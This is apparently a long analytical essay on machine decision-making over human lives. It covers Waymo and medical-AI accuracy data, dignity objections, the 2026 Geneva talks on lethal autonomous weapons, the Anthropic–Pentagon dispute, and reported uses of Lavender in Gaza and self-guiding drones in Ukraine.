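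Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined moral agency less strictly in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted a program as a moral agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, can adapt its own rules, and can do good or harm. They called this "mind-less morality". On their account, people can hold such a program accountable by correcting or deleting it, but they cannot blame it.

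When Leo writes that machines have no conscience and bear no responsibility, he denies that AI is a full ethical agent in Moor's sense. Floridi and Sanders could accept both claims and keep their definition of a moral agent, so this disagreement is partly about what the term means. The argument from accuracy does not require AI to be an agent of any kind. Passengers rely on an autopilot because it keeps the aircraft level. A defender of machine decisions can therefore accept everything Leo writes about artificial moral agents and still ask why machines with a better record should not make the decisions.

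### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best evidence of machines acting alone where lives are at stake. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The car decides when to brake, turn or pull out without a person's approval, though remote staff can advise it when it gets stuck.

The most useful study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It compares the crash reports that self-driving car companies must file with the federal government to police records of crashes by human drivers in the same places and years. Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person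 would have reported to the police.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

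The insurers' researchers still had to use mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot work out a crash rate for their cars. The Waymo finding does not show that driverless cars in general are safer.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is more recent and covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, very close to the insurers' figure, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. They had about 3 of these serious crashes, while human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58. A fair estimate, then, is that insisting on human drivers would have led to 55 more serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was peer-reviewed, applied the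 same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars with fewer safety features. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The company's comparison also leaves out freeways and heavy snow. Still, driverless taxis replace the drivers a city has, so the average driver is a reasonable standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complained that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

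Driverless taxis are designed to avoid hitting anyone, so their record is good evidence for letting machines protect people but much weaker evidence for letting them choose whom to kill.

### Medical trials

Most medical AI advises a doctor, and the strongest trial so far tested such a system. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their breast scans. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Swedish public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial, according to its published abstract.

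The trial's main measure was how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, after a scan that had seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This is the 12% cut in the AusDoc headline, but with about 53,000 women in each group it comes to some 82 cases against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial concluded only that the new method was not meaningfully worse than the old one.

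Other results favour AI more clearly. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (epocrates). AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women in ordinary screening and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists there chose when to use the program, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

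In the Swedish trial, a program decided whether a scan got a second reader. A woman whose scan scored 9 had one reader instead of two, because the program had rated her risk as low. The trial suggests that women as a group were better off with this arrangement. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that a program can replace radiologists entirely.

Medical programs that act alone are rarer. In 2018 Abràmoff and colleagues tested one that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes and indicates to a family doctor's staff whether to send the patient to a specialist. No specialist checks the image first. The program caught 87% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Its maker paid for the trial, which compared the program with expert graders but not with eye doctors at work. The program may well be less accurate than a good specialist,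 but many people with diabetes never see one and would not be tested at all without it.

### 3,000 errors against 1,000

Suppose the staff of an office make 100,000 decisions a year and get 3% of them wrong, while a program would get 1% wrong. With no other information, anyone should choose the program, since it would spare 2,000 people a wrong decision each year.

The totals don't show who bears the errors. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants belong to a minority and the staff treat everyone alike, making 300 of their errors in minority cases and 2,700 in the rest. The program was trained mostly on majority cases, and it gets 0.5% of those wrong but 5.5% of the minority's. That makes 450 errors in the majority and 550 in the minority. The total is still 1,000, but a minority applicant's risk has nearly doubled. The argument began with a selfish reason to prefer the machine, and she no longer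 has it. A utilitarian may still choose the program, but anyone who thinks that some people's gains cannot simply make up for other people's losses has to hesitate.

Even if the groups fare equally well and the program wrongs 1,000 people instead of the 3,000 the staff would have wronged, the staff might have decided some of those 1,000 cases correctly.

Errors can also repeat. Different officials make different mistakes, so a person one official wrongly refuses may succeed with another. Identical copies of a program, given the same facts, will usually make the same mistake in every office. If 1,000 decisions are made a day for 100 days, an average error rate of 1% could mean ten errors every day, or 99 days with no errors and one on which every decision is wrong. Such a day would be a scandal in a benefits office, but in an army it could be a massacre. An enemy who learned how to fool one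 copy of the targeting software could fool them all.

In one incident, for example, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction area on a California freeway (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt, but the state barred the company from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

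One correction to a shared program can reach every copy quickly, which is impossible with human drivers, but the correction has to work. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the new software by then (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Eleven months later, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reported that federal regulators were investigating why the violations had continued. None of the incidents had involved a collision as of January 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Investigators traced one of the violations to a mistake by a human remote assistant (School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*, 2026).

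Appeals can reverse the ranking. If appeals correct 80% of the staff's errors, 600 remain. If they correct only 20% of the program's, perhaps because nobody can explain its results or reviewers trust it too much, 800 remain, and the office using the program does more lasting harm despite making fewer errors initially. The obvious response is to keep the program and improve the appeals.

That response is not available for killing. Appeals limit the damage from a less accurate first decision, so accuracy matters most where no appeal is possible. Leo forbids delegating irreversible decisions, yet those are the ones where a more accurate machine would prevent the most harm. He can reply that a program's repeated errors also do the most harm there, because it might make a hundred before anyone notices the pattern, and none of them can be undone. Whether greater accuracy outweighs this risk depends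 on the machine.

### The dignity objection

Some opponents of lethal machines would object even to one that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, asked governments in a 2013 report to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He raised the possibility that it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, however well it follows the law. He later based this objection on dignity, arguing that a machine processes its target as data and that the target has no chance to appeal to the humanity of whoever is deciding.

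The American philosopher Peter Asaro used a legal argument to reach a similar view in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared killing in war with a criminal trial, where the accused is entitled to have a person consider the case. He argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has weighed the reasons for it, so a killing decided by a machine is arbitrary even when the target is lawful.

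The argument from accuracy relies on error rates, which include wrongful deaths but leave out enemy soldiers whom a machine correctly identifies and kills. Those deaths count as successes, yet Heyns and Asaro think that these soldiers have been wronged too.

Critics answer that being killed by a missile a human fired is no better for the victim than being killed by an autonomous weapon. The crew may be hundreds of kilometres away with only a set of coordinates, and the people at the target can't plead with anyone. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to dignity for roughly this reason.

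The critics are right about the victim's experience, so the objection must be about the decision to strike. A missile crew can ask who is at the target and call off the strike, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may never know whom it will find. This difference disappears if the commander has examined the target area as carefully as a missile crew would.

The harder problem is that if machines killed half as many civilians by mistake as humans do, banning them for the sake of dignity would mean more civilian deaths. Most of those civilians would presumably rather live. A defender can reply that protecting rights often leads to some deaths, as when courts free dangerous people because the police obtained evidence unlawfully. But the people harmed by that rule are also protected by it at their own trials, while a dead civilian gains nothing from having been killed by a human.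 Dignity seems a good reason for preferring human decisions only when the error rates are close. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in 2019 that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone.

### What evidence can settle

Research can establish whether a machine makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, which groups those errors affect, whether they recur after a fix, and how many are corrected on appeal. It has largely answered the first question for Waymo's taxis and for breast screening in Sweden, and the evidence suggests that the machine makes fewer errors. Anyone who opposed those systems only because they thought people were more accurate should have changed their mind by now.

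No army has published a study of weapons comparable to the insurers' crash study, and one would be hard to do. Crashes leave wrecks and police reports, and a cancer that screening missed eventually becomes apparent, but after an air strike investigators often cannot find out whether a dead man was a fighter. Armies could run targeting software in the background while people made the decisions, then compare the software's choices with theirs. They would learn something about how well the software identifies targets without letting it kill anyone, but they would not learn whether weapons that are easier to use lead to more wars, as Leo fears.

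Part of the comparison would also require moral judgment. The laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but they don't specify how to weigh one against the other. To score a program on that rule, researchers would need correct answers, which could only come from people's judgments about such cases. A program might match those judgments more reliably than a tired officer does. But a lower error rate would not settle the disagreement between Arkin and Leo over whether matching them is enough, or whether a human must also make the judgment about the person who is going to die.

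## Governments divided between a weapons treaty and national rules

Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Most governments now want a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. A smaller group, which includes the United States and Russia, prefers to rely on existing laws of war and each country's own rules. Leo gave the August address less than three months before a conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep drafting for two more years.

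### A convention that one state can block

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons that cause needless suffering or that soldiers cannot aim at military targets alone. Its five protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the number of parties as 128. The Holy See is one of them, so the pope's diplomats take part as full members.

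The parties meet in Geneva every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, so in practice a proposal fails if a single state objects. The purpose of this rule is to ensure that any protocol the CCW adopts has the consent of the states that make the weapons, since a majority could easily pass a ban that every major military power ignored. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban later. But none of their armies depended on blinding lasers, and all three countries are investing heavily in autonomy.

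In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft what might become a treaty without first settling whether it would be one. Their Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session.

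On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the experts' report heavily watered down. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

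Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban the worst autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the laws of war, set out a detailed version in 2021. Its proposal would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, such as one that keeps changing its own targeting rules after launch. It would also ban any autonomous weapon that attacks people.

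Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a restricted time and in a restricted area with no civilians. A person would have to be able to step in and switch them off. For example, an army could send a drone to search for enemy radars over a stretch of sea for an hour, but could not program it to attack anyone carrying a rifle.

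A narrower version has more support among military powers. It would prohibit only autonomous weapons that no one could use without breaking the laws of war. Those weapons are already unlawful, so the prohibition would add little, and a drone that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians could be legal. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat presiding over the November conference, similarly said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that states had to work out which weapons humanitarian law allows them to forbid and which they can only regulate.

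Neither version would fully enforce Leo's rule on lethal decisions. The narrower one would permit a machine to kill soldiers if it did so accurately. The ICRC's would still allow a machine to attack a tank, which usually carries a crew of three or four.

### The case for a treaty

The Holy See argues, as in the encyclical, that a machine cannot make the moral judgment that killing requires and that weapons that are easier to use make war more likely. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that Francis and Leo both added the political argument that leaders who hand lethal decisions to algorithms no longer feel the moral weight of those decisions.

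The ICRC relies more on law. The laws of war impose duties on people. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and cancel an attack that would do excessive harm, and can hardly do either without knowing what a weapon will hit, or when. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and recognising that a man is trying to surrender requires understanding what he is doing as well as seeing him clearly. Existing law does not specify how large an area or how long a time is too much for one commander to answer for, but a treaty could.

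Supporters also argue that rules are easier to agree on before a weapon becomes common. Activists told the Associated Press that armies in some conflicts had used drones able to strike independently, but not yet on a large scale. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in November that such weapons could soon be widely accessible (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). If he is right, countries that can't afford an advanced air force have a reason to want limits, because neighbours and rebel groups may acquire these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups co-founded by Human Rights Watch, has called for prohibitions and regulations since 2013.

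On 25 August 2026, three days before Leo spoke to the administrators, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal on autonomous weapons. They had first appealed together in 2023, asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They now warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they identified as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to the Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). They said that the gap between what the technology can do and what the law covers had widened, and they called the November conference the clearest path to negotiations. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that ministers and UN officials also called for negotiations at a New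 York forum in September.

Leo joined them on Friday 30 October, when he said in a speech at the Vatican that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as Silverman reported. He had not asked governments to act in the August address. The encyclical had asked only for a shared framework, so the speech moved him closer to Francis, who wanted a ban and a treaty.

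Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because victims would face "a faceless entity" and the people responsible would be harder to find. He asked for international institutions where people could examine and challenge AI decisions and obtain a remedy. He did not say whether the ban should cover every autonomous weapon or only those that attack people. A government that supported the ICRC's proposal could fairly claim to have taken the kind of step he meant.

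### The case for existing law and national rules

The United States, Russia, India and Israel hold that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Under these laws, armies must spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. Russia has long said that these rules need no additions for autonomous weapons, and India has called a binding treaty premature. American and Israeli diplomats have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, which is Arkin's argument from the previous section, and that a ban might keep armies from using weapons that would save civilians.

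Autonomous weapons are hard to define. A guided missile that picks out a ship by its shape has some autonomy, and so does a mine. In 2018 China proposed treating an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, acted without any human involvement from start to finish, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and learned beyond its makers' expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban on it without giving anything up. The September text suggests that states can agree on a definition, but one loose enough for everyone to accept may settle very little about what to prohibit.

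The fear that rivals will cheat is harder to answer. Inspectors can count missiles and dig up mines, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look the same as one that doesn't. The difference can be a software update installed the night before a battle. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. A government that expects an enemy to cheat in the same way may think that it alone would obey a new treaty.

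These states also need automation for defence. When dozens of missiles or drones approach at once, a crew cannot approve each shot in time. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful.

Hardly anyone proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that would cover missile defence, though missile defence would be a good reason to reject a total ban. The ICRC's version would let a ship's gun shoot down missiles because they are objects, not people. Jamming is a better argument against the treaty, since a drone that loses contact with its operator may be chasing a soldier. Armies want such a drone to be able to finish the attack on its own, and the treaty would prohibit that.

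### What the American directive requires

One of the best-known national rules is the United States' Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not mean that a person will approve every attack, though many people read it that way. The directive permits autonomous weapons, and American officials have explained that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then leave the weapon to find each target.

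Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before soldiers receive them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy trying to fool it, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within the commander's limits. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, including those that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

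Leo's requirement of human control is stricter than the American directive, which a commander could satisfy without knowing that a particular person was about to die. But the directive requires officials to examine a weapon before troops depend on it, and few of the other countries that oppose a treaty have published anything as detailed.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing a new contract with the Defense Department. By then the department had changed its approach to its AI suppliers. In an AI strategy published on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. A supplier that accepts those words cannot forbid a lawful military use, and neither American law nor the directive forbids autonomous weapons as such.

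### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, rejected this. It had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no plans for either, but that a private company could not dictate how the armed forces use a tool within the law.

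Hegseth gave the company until the evening of Friday 27 February 2026. The day before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it could not in good conscience agree. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help with research to improve it. Like Arkin, he wanted armies to wait until the machines were good enough, which would not satisfy Leo.

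About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government had previously reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night and said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That last condition leaves the decision about human control to the department, which writes the policy.

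Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies while the cases continued, but in April it was still excluded from Defense Department contracts.

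The quarrel shows that a supplier's own rules can do little when a government has other suppliers. It also weakens the claim that national rules already provide the necessary limits. If department policy had clearly prohibited fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's exception for them would not have restricted the department any further, and the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

### Votes at the United Nations

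States that cannot get what they want in Geneva can take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them show how many states support each position.

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and asked the parties in Geneva to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, joined Israel and Russia in opposing this one.

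The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on these resolutions first, usually about a month earlier. In the committee, 161 states voted in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The October 2026 figure of 163, from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is presumably also a committee vote. Support has therefore stayed about the same for three years, and the important change is that the United States has switched sides.

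Voting for a resolution does not commit a state to negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, counted 130 states that had at some time supported a binding agreement. By early September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Opposition is more common among the governments most active in the talks. Of the 26 that spoke most at the experts' March session, 13 supported a binding agreement, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

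### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. He said the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and held their discussions informally all week.

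Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in a year. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Løvold described how the proposal grew weaker. By Thursday evening someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft proposed negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether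 it would be legally binding. Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold is a campaigner, but other accounts agree with his on the main points. Rauf also said that Russia had insisted on removing the prohibitions and restrictions, and Thöni confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States opposed a mandate for a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is less clear what the Americans did in the last few hours, when the objections Løvold and Rauf described came from Russia.

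The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The experts will continue drafting it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties would then have to adopt the instrument, again by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty at either stage.

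Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. The Swiss government welcomed it as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the agreement watered down. Four days after the conference's last full day of talks, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take the conduct of war beyond human control, according to the ICRC (2026).

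The new mandate is a small advance because it covers an instrument, while the old one covered only the elements of an instrument. The word "elaborate" does not necessarily rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But states had agreed from the start that the cybercrime text would be a convention, whereas in Geneva they put off deciding what kind of instrument they would write.

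### Whether a treaty works without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, as states have done before. When the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and its Oslo Process led to a ban in 2008. Rauf expects states may try an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons if the next two years produce nothing.

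The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the landmine treaty. Its members have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, partly because of clearance work and the end of some wars. New wars then pushed them up again. The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and promised in 2014 not to use them outside the Korean peninsula.

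The record since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is worse. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all fear a Russian attack, have left that treaty since December 2025. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions ban.

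Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines. Most large armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, and photographs of injured children persuaded the public that they should give them up. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, where Hegseth has said they account for most of this year's casualties. Pilots still control many of these drones, and armies want autonomy largely so that drones keep working when jammed. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to identify than mines, because an inspector would have to examine a drone's software to tell whether it was autonomous.

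A treaty without the major powers would probably still restrain its members and make exports and investment more difficult. It might also slow the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to smaller armies, one of Türk's fears. It would be unlikely to stop either Russia or the United States from using such weapons in a war it thought it might lose. Campaigners have good evidence from landmines when they promise the more limited effects, but not when they promise that a treaty would stop the major powers.

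### Whether national rules bind anyone in wartime

The same history gives less support to national rules, because the United States has repeatedly changed its own and other governments could only complain. In 2008 the Defense Department promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. It dropped the promise in 2017, with the deadline approaching and no adequate replacement available. American policy on landmines has changed with the president. Barack Obama restricted their use in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

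The department can also rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. It can waive a review in cases of urgent military need, which is when a commander would most want to avoid one. Outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the directive properly, and an enemy has little reason to believe that they do. The laws of war are more durable, but governments that reject a treaty because rivals would cheat are asking others to trust rules that are even easier to break unnoticed.

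Leaving a treaty is slower and more public than dropping a national rule. A member of the landmine ban must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The five countries on or near Russia's border followed that procedure in peacetime. Ukraine, which could not lawfully leave during the war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Other members could still object that Ukraine was breaking a specific obligation, whereas nobody could have made that objection when the Pentagon abandoned its own deadline for cluster munitions.

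## How far machines already decide about human lives

Leo XIV said in August that decisions concerning human life "are being entrusted to machines", a claim that can be checked against existing systems. The clearest case of a machine deciding alone comes from public administration, his audience's own field, and involved only simple arithmetic. In war, the public evidence mostly shows software proposing targets and people approving them. It is much harder to find out how carefully they do so, because armies keep the details secret and most of the people who describe them speak anonymously.

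### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of a computer picking people to kill is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*. It relies on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the officers, Lavender took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned which features known militants shared, such as belonging to certain chat groups or changing phones often, and searched for them in everyone else. It then gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the score above which a person became a suspect, and lowering it made the list longer. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the list reached as many as 37,000 people, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident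 Database.

An officer looked at each name before authorising a bombing. One of the six said this took about 20 seconds and was mainly to check that the target was a man. The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% correct. According to Common Dreams, the officers accepted that the other 10% did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked. The 10% also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a target at home.

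The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A few days later, army spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024).

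The army was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in a few hectic weeks, so both accounts of the checks could be true, but they contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems. The army does not seem to dispute that digital tools helped it produce targets on a large scale, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) pointed out.

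Lavender only advises, according to the army, while the officers' account is that it chose the targets and a person could veto its choice. It does not launch attacks in either account.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine using video from an onboard camera. Because jammers, trees and buildings often cut the radio link just before impact, drone makers on both sides have added software for the last stage of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, usually from a few hundred metres to a kilometre or two away. The software stores what the target looks like, finds it again in each new video frame, and steers towards it even if the link is gone.

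Some drones can use video to steer themselves to a target that a pilot has marked. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The pilot chooses the target, so the machine does not decide whom to kill. But a soldier may surrender in the seconds after the pilot marks him, and if the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off, just as gunners for centuries have been unable to call back a shell.

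A drone that finds its own target would be different. In March 2026, Livingstone (2026) reported Ukrainian drone makers' doubts about such targeting in the Air Force Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. One of them, Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian company that spoke to Livingstone said it left the final strike to a person. These are manufacturers talking about their own products, and soldiers may use them differently.

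Public evidence does not prove that a machine has ever chosen and killed a person on its own. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has examined V2U wrecks, but it also has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming. A wreck can show what the software was able to do, but seldom whether it chose the target on its last flight. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that Turkish-made drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. They wrote that the drones could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way.

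### Maven and the wars on Iran

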